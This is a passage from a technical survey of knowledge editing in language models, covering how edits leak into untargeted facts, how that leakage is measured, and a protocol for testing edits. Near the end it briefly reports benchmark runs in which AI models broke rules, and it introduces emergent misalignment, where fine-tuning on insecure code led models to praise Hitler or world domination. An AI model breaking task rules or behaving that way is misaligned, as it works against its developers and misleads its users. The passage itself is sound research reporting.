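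| Llama 3.1 (8B), MEMIT, 2,000 at once | 91.6% / 93.0% | 35.9% / 37.4% | 4.0% / 37.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B), MEMIT, 5,000 at once | 76.7% / 71.8% | 41.2% / 39.0% | 31.9% / 68.9% | 88.2% |
| OLMo-2, AlphaEdit, 10,000 at once | 36.0% / 36.4% | 74.8% / 71.8% | 76.1% / 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit, 10,000 at once | 45.9% / 41.5% | 74.1% / 73.0% | 74.4% / 70.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3, AlphaEdit, 10,000 at once | 62.0% / 47.4% | 59.1% / 61.9% | 2.6% / 75.9% | 88.2% |
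| Qwen3, AlphaEdit, 5,000 in sequence | 81.4% / 85.3% | 57.3% / 36.9% | 0.2% / 56.5% | 88.2% |

Moir prevented large losses of mathematical ability with MEMIT, and with AlphaEdit on Qwen3. It made little difference with AlphaEdit on the other two models, which lost hardly any ability without it. The most striking result is for Qwen3 after 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, where GSM8K accuracy was 79.9% with Moir and 10.9% with Wikipedia. But by then the Wikipedia version predicted only 38.8% of the new answers' tokens correctly, so many of its edits had failed anyway.

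Neighbouring facts were often preserved slightly less well with Moir, and much less well in the last row of the table. This makes sense if encyclopedia text is good at protecting encyclopedic facts, although the Moir edits in that row were also a little stronger.

OLMo-2's developers have published the mixture of text they trained it on, so Kwon and colleagues could compute the matrix from that as well as from the usual Wikipedia text. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, GSM8K accuracy was 35.2% with the usual Wikipedia text and 48.5% with the training mixture. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the training mixture raised the score from 14.0% to 23.8%, but a different copy of Wikipedia, with no code added, raised it to 23.2%. Some of these gains could be noise because HumanEval is so small, but a shortage of code in Wikipedia can't fully explain the lower score.

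### The same relation for other subjects

Random text seldom contains the facts closest to an edit, so Hewitt and colleagues wrote "hard negatives", texts where a model is likely to overapply what it has just learned. After teaching a model that Luca de Meo runs Renault, for instance, they asked it about the heads of companies that weren't in the training set, to check that it didn't name de Meo for those too. Other hard negatives kept the subject and changed the property. For example, a model that had just learned some capitals had to name Kyoto in a passage about Japan's temples.

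Hewitt and colleagues used the hard negatives only for testing. They trained with a KL penalty on ordinary web text, which was mostly enough. Across the Pythia family of language models, editing did little harm on hard negatives compared with the differences between small and large models. However, the researchers kept only cautious edits, rejecting any that raised the model's overall loss by more than 0.01%.

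The exception was an edit meant to make "he" and "she" equally likely after job titles. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights, both made the models noticeably worse at repeating a pronoun that the passage had already used for a nurse. Web text contains such passages, but probably too few for the penalty to preserve this ability.

More direct evidence also suggests that nearby facts need the most protection. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped edits to GPT-J by how similar the keys of the surrounding facts were to the edited key. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were closer to the edited key, and when they were tightly clustered. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the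 distances experimentally, but it agrees with the formulas for leakage.

### Other facts about the same subject

By that measure, other facts about the edited subject are most at risk. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of updating the president of the United States, which shouldn't affect the model's answer about the capital. They built a test of such facts and ran it on several editors, including versions of ROME and MEMIT that add other facts about the subject to each edit as constraints. The table shows the percentage of these facts that each model got right.

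| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 87.6% | 80.9% |
| ROME | 49.5% | 50.3% | 53.0% |
| ROME with same-subject constraints | 50.8% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| MEMIT | 49.6% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| MEMIT with same-subject constraints | 49.8% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.4% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| DiKE | 55.0% | 71.3% | 70.6% |

ROME lowered Llama 3's score by about 28 points on this test. On the usual test, which checks the same relation for other subjects, it lowered the score by 8.6 points (85.9% to 77.3%). The gap is large, though the two tests use different measures. The edits were about equally strong, with every method in the table succeeding at least 97% of the time on GPT-J and Llama 3.

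The extra constraints recovered between a fifth and a third of the loss on the two larger models and almost none of it on GPT-2 XL. They couldn't recover much more because these editors give prompts about the tower's location nearly the same key as prompts about its height.

Zhang and colleagues' method, DiKE, works on the value instead. It first trains a small network to split a subject's vector into a part related to the edited relation and a part for everything else. The training requires the related part alone to be enough for the model to give the fact in question, and the other part to be enough for other facts about the subject. The edit then looks for a new value by changing only the related part.

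DiKE also adds a penalty on changes to the unrelated part. If W₃ is the matrix that reads the unrelated part from the subject's vector, the final update is

Δ = (I + W₃ᵀW₃)⁻¹ Δ_MEMIT

where Δ_MEMIT is the update that MEMIT's formula would give for the new value. Along an output direction that W₃ picks up with strength s, the update shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + s²). The covariance matrix does something similar to the key. The difference matters when two prompts share a key and so receive the same shift, because DiKE can steer that shift away from the directions that carry the tower's height.

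The network needs other facts about each subject only during training, so nobody has to collect identity pairs for each new edit. Only about 1.4% of the test subjects appeared in its training data. DiKE still leaves Llama 3 about ten points below the unedited model, so it reduces the entanglement but doesn't remove it.

### Prompts that share words with the edit

Some editors leave the weights unchanged and store each edit in a list outside the model. They compare the activations for a new prompt with those for each edited prompt. If the new prompt's activations are close enough to an edited prompt's, the stored answer replaces the model's own. Otherwise the model runs as usual. An identity pair in such a system is a prompt that shouldn't trigger the stored answer.

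*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) found that the distance between prompts often reflects wording more than meaning. After an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can be closer to the edited prompt than the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is. In that case, no distance threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the Portsmouth prompt.

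They call this lexical bias, but the name may be a little too narrow. On average, the irrelevant prompts in their sample overlapped with the edit no more than the paraphrases did, by a standard count of shared words. Word order and sentence form may therefore matter as well as vocabulary.

Their editor, PENME, passes the activations through a small network before measuring distance. Let d be the distance between an edited prompt and another prompt after this step. Training minimises

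- ½d² if the other prompt is a paraphrase, which pulls the two together
- ½ max(0, m − d)² if it is an irrelevant prompt or a different edit, which pushes them apart until they are at least m away from each other

The table shows how often an irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than a paraphrase was, on 500 examples the network hadn't trained on.

| Model | Original activations | After PENME's network |
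|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 46% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 10% | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 11% | 0% |

With 2,000 edits to Llama 2, PENME gave the new answer on 90.6% of paraphrases and left 86.9% of irrelevant prompts alone. GRACE, an earlier editor of this type, left 99.7% of irrelevant prompts alone but recognised only 0.2% of paraphrases, because it used a very tight threshold. Loosening PENME's threshold also captures more paraphrases but triggers edits on more irrelevant prompts. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* attributes some of the remaining errors to training, which doesn't push every irrelevant prompt equally far away from the edits.

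The protection doesn't carry over fully to other kinds of input. Rizwan and colleagues trained PENME's network on 2,000 examples from CounterFact, a dataset whose irrelevant prompts look much like the edits, and then froze it. On new CounterFact edits to Llama 2, it left 87.1% of irrelevant prompts alone, as good as before. On ZsRE, where the irrelevant questions are unrelated to the edits and should be easy, it left only 71.6% alone, compared with 98.7% for a network trained on ZsRE itself. Training on hard examples was evidently not enough to protect ordinary ones, which is a reason to mix sources.

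### How many identity pairs for each edit pair?

The proportions of a mixture also affect the result. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used multi-task DAS on Llama 3.1 to change a city's language in the *RAVEL* benchmark. They sampled five pairs about language for every pair about one of the other attributes, such as continent or time zone, to emphasize the change in language while still discouraging side effects.

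A sampling ratio does the same job as the weight λ. With five edit pairs for each identity pair, the average loss is

⅚ × L_edit + ⅙ × L_identity = ⅚ × (L_edit + 0.2 × L_identity)

so a ratio of 5:1 is equivalent to equal sampling with λ = 0.2. In the original *RAVEL* recipe, the isolation loss has a weight of 1.

Even with this tilt towards the target, the intervention was only 14.3% accurate on held-out pairs. It worked about 98% of the time when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking, but the right answer doesn't change in those cases, so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the training preserved the other attributes by giving up most of the information about language. They didn't compare different ratios, so 5:1 is an example rather than a recommendation.

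### Consequences that have to change

The more closely identity pairs resemble the edit, the more likely it is that some of their outputs should change. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the tower's height should stay the same, but its country, the river it stands beside and the nearest airport should change. Collecting facts about the tower automatically and holding them all fixed would train the model to place it in both Rome and France.

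Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, set out to separate the two kinds. They call the follow-on changes that an edit requires its ripple effects, and their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks 5,000 edits against six criteria. Four of them concern answers that should change and two concern answers that should not. For the tower, they would look something like this:

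| Criterion | Example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Changes to Italy |
| Facts about the new answer | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | Changes to the Tiber |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Where is the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair? | Changes to Rome |
| Other names for the subject | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Changes to Rome |
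| Unaffected relations | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | Stays the same |
| Other correct answers | (Applies only to questions with several answers) | Stay the same |

An example of the last criterion is giving the musician Prince an extra sibling, which shouldn't make the model forget his sister Tyka Nelson.

Some edits affect far more facts than others. Cohen and colleagues point out that moving Rome to France would also move the Colosseum and change the language people speak there. They call the number of affected facts an edit's severity, which tends to be higher for well-known subjects. To keep the benchmark manageable, they wrote the logical rules by hand for a fixed set of relations and considered only facts within two steps of the edited one.

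The editors they tested often installed the new fact but not its consequences. Huang and colleagues later measured both kinds of failure on RippleEdits for five editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors made 62.5% of the follow-on changes they should have made and disturbed 64.7% of the facts they should have preserved. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, disturbed the most (71.2%). GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to find related facts, made the most follow-on changes (68.2%) and disturbed the fewest other facts (54.5%), so the two goals don't always conflict.

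Distance alone can't separate facts that should change from facts that should stay the same, because the tower's country and height are both close to the edit. Huang and colleagues therefore give their editor a list of each. It chooses the values for all the facts on the first list together, limits each shift more strictly when its key resembles a key on the second list, and doesn't make the edit if the chosen values don't produce the right answers. They report improvements of at least 7% on both follow-on changes and preservation. Someone still has to write the lists, or at least the rules that generate them.

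### Who decides where the scope ends?

Researchers disagree about what those rules should be. Cohen and colleagues argue that an edit's consequences follow from logic and the rest of the model's knowledge, and that an edited model should describe the world as it would be after the edit. *RAVEL*'s isolation test holds even implied attributes fixed, which suits someone studying where a model stores a city's country but not someone correcting a fact.

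Papers also disagree about what "ripple effects" means. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the term for unwanted side effects, which it attributes mainly to correlations inside the model. A method that reduces ripple effects in this sense could do badly on RippleEdits.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) questions whether there is always a right answer. Editing research borrowed its goal of consistency from belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational person should update beliefs. The paper argues that this gives the field a weak theoretical basis, partly because people want to make any edit they like and some edits have many unknown consequences. Some claims that researchers edit, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are also too vague to have clear implications.

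The edit "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome," for example, could mean that someone recently moved the tower, in which case Gustave Eiffel's company still built it in Paris for the 1889 World's Fair. It could also mean that the tower was always in Rome, which would require a different history of the fair. Neither the edit nor any fact about the real world determines which meaning is right. Genuine updates are easier because such questions have correct answers. When a country gets a new prime minister, there is a fact about who held the job last year.

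Researchers also disagree about whether answers outside the edit's scope should stay exactly as they were. Hewitt and colleagues considered scoring their hard negatives by whether the model's output distribution had changed, but chose to score them by the probability of the true answer. In their view, it is usually welcome if an edit happens to make the model better at naming Japanese cities. An identity pair would penalise that improvement. Holding the original answers fixed is safer when other people rely on the model's current behaviour, or when the edit is part of an experiment, but harder to justify when the original answer was wrong.

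One practical option is to leave disputed questions out of both lists, so that training neither requires nor forbids a change in their answers. The edited model's answers to these questions will then probably depend on how closely the questions resemble those on the lists.

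## How is leakage into untargeted behaviour measured?

Testers measure leakage by running the same untargeted inputs through the model before and after an edit and comparing the outputs. The result depends on which inputs they pick and what they count as a difference. Researchers have mostly used easy inputs and coarse comparisons, and several studies since 2023 have found large side effects in models that passed the usual tests.

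### Five measures on one prompt

Suppose an edit has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and a tester checks the prompt "The Louvre is in the city of".

| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Lyon | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| London | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rome | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.01 |

"Paris" is still the most likely word, but picking words at random according to these probabilities would now give "Rome" as the Louvre's location 44% of the time, up from 2%.

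The simplest measure is the share of untargeted inputs on which the top answer changes. *MetaKE* (2026) instead reports the share on which it stays the same. The Louvre prompt counts as unchanged. Counting changes requires no answer key, so it also catches changes to answers that were already wrong. It misses changes in confidence, and it treats a harmless switch from "Paris" to "the" the same as a switch to "Rome". The side-effect scores for image classifiers and the isolation score in *RAVEL* are similar counts.

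Accuracy on neighbouring facts is the most common measure for language models. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has ten neighbouring prompts for each of its 21,919 edits. A prompt passes if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer. The Louvre prompt passes again, with 0.50 for the correct answer and 0.44 for the new one. It would also pass with 0.02 and 0.01, even if nearly all the remaining probability were on a third city. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues still used this comparison to test their editor, HiEdit.

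KL divergence gives 0.49 for the Louvre prompt, which is a large change. It responds to any shift in the probabilities but doesn't show which word gained or whether a user would care. Testers usually average it over many positions in ordinary text, which can hide a concentrated leak. If one position in a thousand has a divergence of 2 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.002, so reporting the largest values too helps.

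A tester can also track each answer's rank. "Rome" has risen from fourth place to second, while "Paris" is still first. Ranks matter most when a system shows people several answers. They don't show how far apart the answers are, so "Rome" would also be second with a probability of 0.05.

Researchers use general benchmarks to detect broader damage. *SCAN* (2026), for example, reports a count of unchanged predictions along with scores on datasets such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A few leaked facts barely change a benchmark score, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. If an edit breaks 50 answers out of 1,000 and corrects another 50, accuracy stays the same even though 100 answers have changed.

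### The case against the usual scores

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that the standard specificity scores are poor measures of preservation. They had three main criticisms:

- The scores compare the edited model with a fixed answer from the dataset, when they should compare it with the unedited model. The unedited model may have believed something else, or may have written "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
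- Some scores reward fluency. In teacher forcing, the tester feeds the dataset's answer to the model and checks whether each token would have been the model's top choice, given the correct tokens before it. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.
- Each prompt either passes or fails, although behaviour changes by degrees.

They first scored the unedited Llama 3 on the ZsRE questions described earlier, separating the answers that matched the dataset's in meaning from those that didn't.

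| Llama 3's answer | Share of questions | Exact match with the dataset | Tokens correct under teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the dataset | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| Disagrees | 67% | 0% | 37.6% |

An unedited model has no leakage, but it almost never passes the exact-match test, even on facts it knows. Its teacher-forcing score is nearly as high on questions it gets wrong as on those it gets right. CounterFact's comparison does somewhat better, but still passed 81.2% of the prompts on which Llama 3 disagreed with the dataset.

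In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to install 2,000 facts in Llama 3 at once, and varied the weight λ on the preserved keys. A higher λ should reduce leakage. The table shows the usual score for each dataset and the share of prompts on which the most likely next token stayed the same.

| λ | CounterFact: comparison score | CounterFact: top token kept | ZsRE: teacher-forcing score | ZsRE: top token kept |
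|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% | 43.1% | 38.4% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

At the usual setting, the edit changed the top token on more than half of the ZsRE questions, while the standard score rose by five points. Some of these changes are probably changes of format, since the edits train the model to reply with a bare name, as the dataset does, and exact matches rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. A change of format is still leakage, but it is less worrying than a loss of facts.

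Liu and colleagues propose two replacements that don't need an answer key. The first, which they don't present as new, is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions at the last token of the question. The second is top-k overlap, the share of the original model's k most likely next tokens that are still among the edited model's k most likely. For the Louvre prompt with k = 3, the list changes from Paris, Lyon and London to Paris, Rome and Lyon, so the overlap is two thirds. Changing k makes the test stricter or looser.

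They then scored ten editors on both datasets and used Kendall's τ to check whether each measure ranked them consistently. τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For Llama 3, τ averaged 0.10 for the standard scores and 0.82 for the proposed ones. For GPT-2 XL, the averages were 0.11 and 0.62.

A model's teacher-forcing score can rise, or fall only slightly, even when editing changes most of its top tokens. PMET, a relative of MEMIT, raised Llama 3's score on ZsRE from 38.6% to 47.8%, but the top token stayed the same on only 13.1% of questions. With RLEdit, an editor trained by reinforcement learning, the score fell by two points, but the top token stayed the same on only 1.65% of questions. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored about the same for specificity by the usual comparison (87.2% and 87.7%), but AlphaEdit kept the top token less often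 (71.2% against 76.8%).

The criticism is strongest for ZsRE. On CounterFact, the comparison score ranked the unedited model and the five λ settings in nearly the right order for all three models tested, with τ between 0.87 and 1. On Qwen2.5 it fell from 85.8% to 68.5%, a wide enough range to be useful. The proposed measures follow λ closely, which is unsurprising because both they and the penalty compare the edited model with the original.

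The replacements also have a gap, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because they cover only the first token after the question. If a model's reply changes from "The Louvre is in Paris" to "The Louvre is in Rome", the first token stays the same, and both measures could miss the change.

### Prompts that mention the edit

CounterFact's neighbouring prompts are about other subjects and never mention the edited one. This makes the test easy to pass for editors such as ROME, because they tie the new answer to the subject's key. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made the test harder by putting the edited statement in front of each prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in the city of".

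In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this test along with questions about other properties of the edited subject. They made 1,683 edits, one at a time. The table gives the share of prompts on which the correct answer was more probable than the edit's new answer, before and after editing with ROME.

| Model | Other subjects | Other subjects, edited statement first | Other facts about the same subject |
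|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 82.4% → 80.3% | 62.0% → 30.4% | 79.7% → 11.9% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 87.2% → 82.2% | 64.3% → 52.2% | 92.7% → 29.4% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 80.6% → 72.7% | 58.3% → 8.8% | 83.8% → 15.1% |

GPT-J lost two points on the standard test and 68 on the same-subject test. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, the model tended to give the new city even when asked about the tower's colour.

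When unedited GPT-J is first given a false statement, its score falls from 82.4% to 62.0%, so the edit accounts only for the further fall to 30.4%. A tester without this control would attribute the whole drop to the edit.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the leakage to attention. After an edit, some attention heads in the middle and upper layers put far more weight on the last token of the edited subject, which brings in the new answer. To test this, they replaced the edited GPT-J's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the original model's. The wrong answer's probability fell by 54% on one of the two harder tests and by 90% on the other.

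They then added a penalty to ROME for attention heads that attend to the subject more than any head in that layer of the original model did. The penalty works much like an identity pair, because its target is the original model's attention. On GPT-J, the same-subject score rose from 11.9% to 27.8%, and the score with the edited statement first rose from 30.4% to 49.4%. Most of the same-subject leakage remained, and success on paraphrases fell by about three points.

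### Questions that wrongly draw the new answer

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) introduced EVOKE, a benchmark of questions that resemble the edit but have a different answer. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, one question is which university the founder of Microsoft attended. This is a multi-hop question because it takes two facts to answer, the founder and the founder's university.

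The unedited GPT-J gave the edit's new answer, "Steve Jobs" in this example, an average probability of 0.27% on such questions. This rose to 41.0% after ROME edits and 25.8% after MEMIT edits. ROME edits also raised the probability of the correct answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, so the model could make some use of the new fact even while it repeated the name where it was wrong.

Strictly speaking, this question is in scope because its answer should change with the founder, so the mistake is a failure of generalisation. But it has the same form as the leak on "When was Microsoft founded?", whose answer shouldn't change. On questions like the Microsoft one, ROME raised the average probability of the new answer from 0.6% to 54.2%. Adding other facts about the subject to MEMIT's training data reduced the problem on all of EVOKE's tests of this kind, but adding paraphrases of the edit made it worse.

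These were text-completion tests on old models. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated them on newer models and also asked the multi-hop questions as chat messages. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were as follows.

| Test | Unedited | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, same subject: new answer beats the correct one | 6.3% | 67.3% |
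| Completion, multi-hop: new answer beats the correct one | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| Chat, multi-hop: accuracy score out of 100 | 6.4 | 65.8 |

An AI judge scored the chat answers by how well they fitted the edited fact. The edited model got full marks in 56.7% of cases and none in 24.2%. When it was right, it had usually worked through the two facts in order, which a completion test does not allow.

Next-word probabilities can therefore overstate how often people would see this error in a chat. But Ye and colleagues put only the multi-hop questions in chat form, so it's unclear whether the same-subject leakage would also shrink.

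### Negated questions

Edited models often ignore the word "not", as in the earlier example of Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues tested this by making each edit in a positive form ("is English") and a negative form ("is not English"), then asking each edited model both positive and negative questions. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the exact answer used in the edit after 2,000 MEMIT edits.

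| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

The columns where the edit and the question disagree should be close to zero, but most aren't. The problem is less uniform than the paper's conclusion suggests. For example, after a positive edit on Llama 3, none of the nine editors gave the new answer to more than 8.2% of WikiCounterfact's negated questions.

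The main results also lack an unedited control. This test needs one because "English" is a true and natural way to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", so the original model may have produced it fairly often. The last column is better evidence because an unedited model is unlikely to give English as the mother tongue of a French actress, and an edit stating that it isn't should not make that answer more likely.

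### Correct answers pushed off a list

An edit can push a correct answer down the ranking even if that answer's own score doesn't change. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*, studied this in knowledge graph embeddings, which are models that store each person, place or thing as a vector and rank every possible answer to a query such as "Marie Curie's occupation".

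Suppose the model ranks "chemist" too low for Curie, and an editor changes the vector for "chemist" until it enters the top ten. If "physicist" was tenth, it is now eleventh, and a system that returns ten answers no longer shows it. The new vector also raises "chemist" in the lists for everyone else. Lai and colleagues counted a correct answer as damaged if it was in the top ten before the edit but not after. They checked three places and found the following for 300 edits to one model.

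| Where they looked | Example | Raise the answer's vector | Change the subject's vector to lower its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that use the edited vector | Linus Pauling was a chemist | 0 edits did damage | 25 |
| Other correct answers to the same query | Curie was a physicist | 243 | 14 |
| The same relation for anyone | Einstein was a physicist | 262 | 11 |

In most cases, the first method did damage outside the facts that use the edited vector. A tester who checked only those facts would have called it perfectly local and preferred it to the second method.

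In a larger test of 1,000 edits, raising the answer's vector always got it into the top ten, but only 23% of edits did so without displacing any correct answer in the relation. The average edit displaced about 15 correct answers. Holding the promoted answer's score fixed in every protected query prevented this damage, but only 1.4% of those edits succeeded. The learned editor KGEditor put its target in the top ten in 99.2% of cases and displaced at least one correct answer in 12.4%.

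A side-effect rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many facts were checked, because checking more facts gives more chances to find damage. When Lai and colleagues checked up to 500 facts per relation, one compromise method succeeded without damage in 63.8% of edits. The figure fell to 32.8% when they checked up to 5,000.

### Folding the damage into one score

Some benchmarks combine an edit's benefit and its side effects. WeightBench tests how well general-purpose language models can read, repair and write the weights of other networks without training them. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, score each task as

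score = gain × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

For a repair, the gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. D is the drop on held-out benchmarks such as MMLU, u is the share of the allowed edit size used, and c is the share of the allowed computation used. With the constant set to 2.23, a 10% drop in benchmark performance multiplies the score by 0.8. The factors for u and c can each lower the score by at most 10%, so they mainly separate edits that are otherwise similar.

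Multiplying the factors means that a harmless edit with no benefit scores zero. It also means that very different edits can get the same score. Ignoring size and computation, these three all score 0.72:

| Edit | Gain | Benchmark drop |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker but clean | 0.72 | None |
| Strong with some damage | 0.90 | 10% |
| Complete with more damage | 1.00 | About 15% |

Which one is best depends on what the network is for, and the score settles that question in advance through the constant 2.23.

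The damage term, D, can also miss side effects, as benchmark accuracy generally can. WeightBench sets D to zero if performance stays level or improves, no matter how many individual answers changed. An edit that made a model place every Paris landmark in Rome might barely change its MMLU score.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404 on the 13 repair tasks, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.571 on the nine it attempted. Marasini and colleagues conclude that the models largely failed to make targeted repairs without collateral damage. It is impossible to tell from the averages how much of the shortfall came from damage and how much from weak repairs. The averages also include zeros for runs that broke the rules or triggered an automatic check that nobody had yet reviewed. Publishing the gain and the drop separately would make the results much easier to interpret.

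### A protocol for testing an edit

These studies suggest a fairly simple procedure.

1. **Keep the test inputs apart from the identity set.** Training reduces leakage on the identity pairs directly, so a good result on them says little about other inputs. Rewordings of the same fact should all go on the same side of the split. If "Which city is the Louvre in?" is an identity pair, "The Louvre is in the city of" is not an independent test.

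2. **Grade the inputs by distance from the edit, and report each grade separately.** For the Eiffel Tower, the nearest group would be other facts about the tower, followed by other Paris landmarks, with and without the edited statement in front. Unrelated facts, ordinary text and code would come last. A single average mostly reflects whichever group has the most prompts. Huang and colleagues, for example, scored the two preservation criteria in RippleEdits separately.

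3. **Run the unedited model as a control.** If the test generates text by random sampling, run the original model twice and count how often it disagrees with itself. If that happens on 4% of prompts, and the edited model differs from the original on 6%, the edit probably accounts for only about two points. Comparing probabilities directly avoids most of this noise. The control should also see every unusual prompt, such as a negated question or one that opens with a false statement.

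4. **Make a random edit of equal size.** Add a random matrix with the same sum of squared entries to the same weights, and repeat this several times. If random edits do as much harm to ordinary text, the harm probably comes from disturbing the weights at all, and has little to do with the content of the edit. For a rank-one edit such as ROME's, a sharper control replaces only the shift r with a random vector of the same length. It disturbs every key by the same amount as the real edit but has no particular connection to Rome.

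5. **Compare edits at matched strength.** In Liu and colleagues' comparison of ten editors, WISE kept the top token on 97.7% of CounterFact prompts, far more than any other editor. But only 18.0% of its edits succeeded, and the unedited model already passed 7.6% of those tests. A success rate is too coarse for matching strong edits. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, ROME and PMET both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the edited prompts, yet the new answer's average probability on paraphrases was 80.3% with ROME and 54.8% with PMET. PMET also leaked less on same-subject questions, and its weaker edits may be part of the reason. It is better to tune both edits until the new answer has the same probability, or to plot leakage against strength over a range of settings.

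The tester should also decide what counts as a leak before looking at the results. A leak could be a flipped answer, or a KL divergence larger than nearly all of those between repeated runs of the control.

### How much does a clean result rule out?

Suppose a tester tries n independent inputs and finds no leaks. The true leak rate p could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

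(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Inputs tested, no leaks found | Exact upper 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

So 300 clean inputs rule out only leak rates above about 1%. At a rate just under that, a model that handles a million untargeted requests a day could still change thousands of answers each day. A single leak among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

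In one of Lai and colleagues' models, an exact edit that left every protected score unchanged was possible for only 191 targets, and all 191 edits worked without damage. They report a lower bound of 98.1% on the success rate, which allows a failure rate of up to 1.9%. The rule of three would give 1.6%. Their figure is higher because they used a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7.

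The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Ten wordings of each of 30 facts make 300 prompts, but if leakage into one wording of a fact usually means leakage into the others, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent inputs. In Lai and colleagues' study, edits to the same relation tended to have similar outcomes. For the method that succeeded without damage in 32.8% of cases, treating every edit as independent gave a 95% interval of 29.8% to 35.8%. Accounting for the grouping by relation widened the interval to 22.8% to 45.1%.

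The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Finding no leaks in three hundred Wikipedia paragraphs bounds the leak rate on Wikipedia paragraphs, but not on questions about the Eiffel Tower's height. Each group of inputs in the protocol therefore needs its own sample and bound, and the groups closest to the edit need the largest samples if even rare leaks there would matter.

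## Which side effects do the standard tests miss?

A leakage test can only detect changes in a model's output on the inputs chosen for the test. Training can alter a model's behaviour on questions with no obvious link to the training data, where few testers would look. It can also alter activations on ordinary text while the model's answers stay much the same. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from fine-tuning on a narrow topic, which usually changes far more weights than a fact edit but raises the same question of how far a change spreads.

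### From insecure code to everything else

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, and the standard examples here involve Hitler or world domination. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published hadn't expected it. It also reports the effect in three families of models, some with only half a billion parameters, and shows that training a single rank-one LoRA adapter is enough to cause it.

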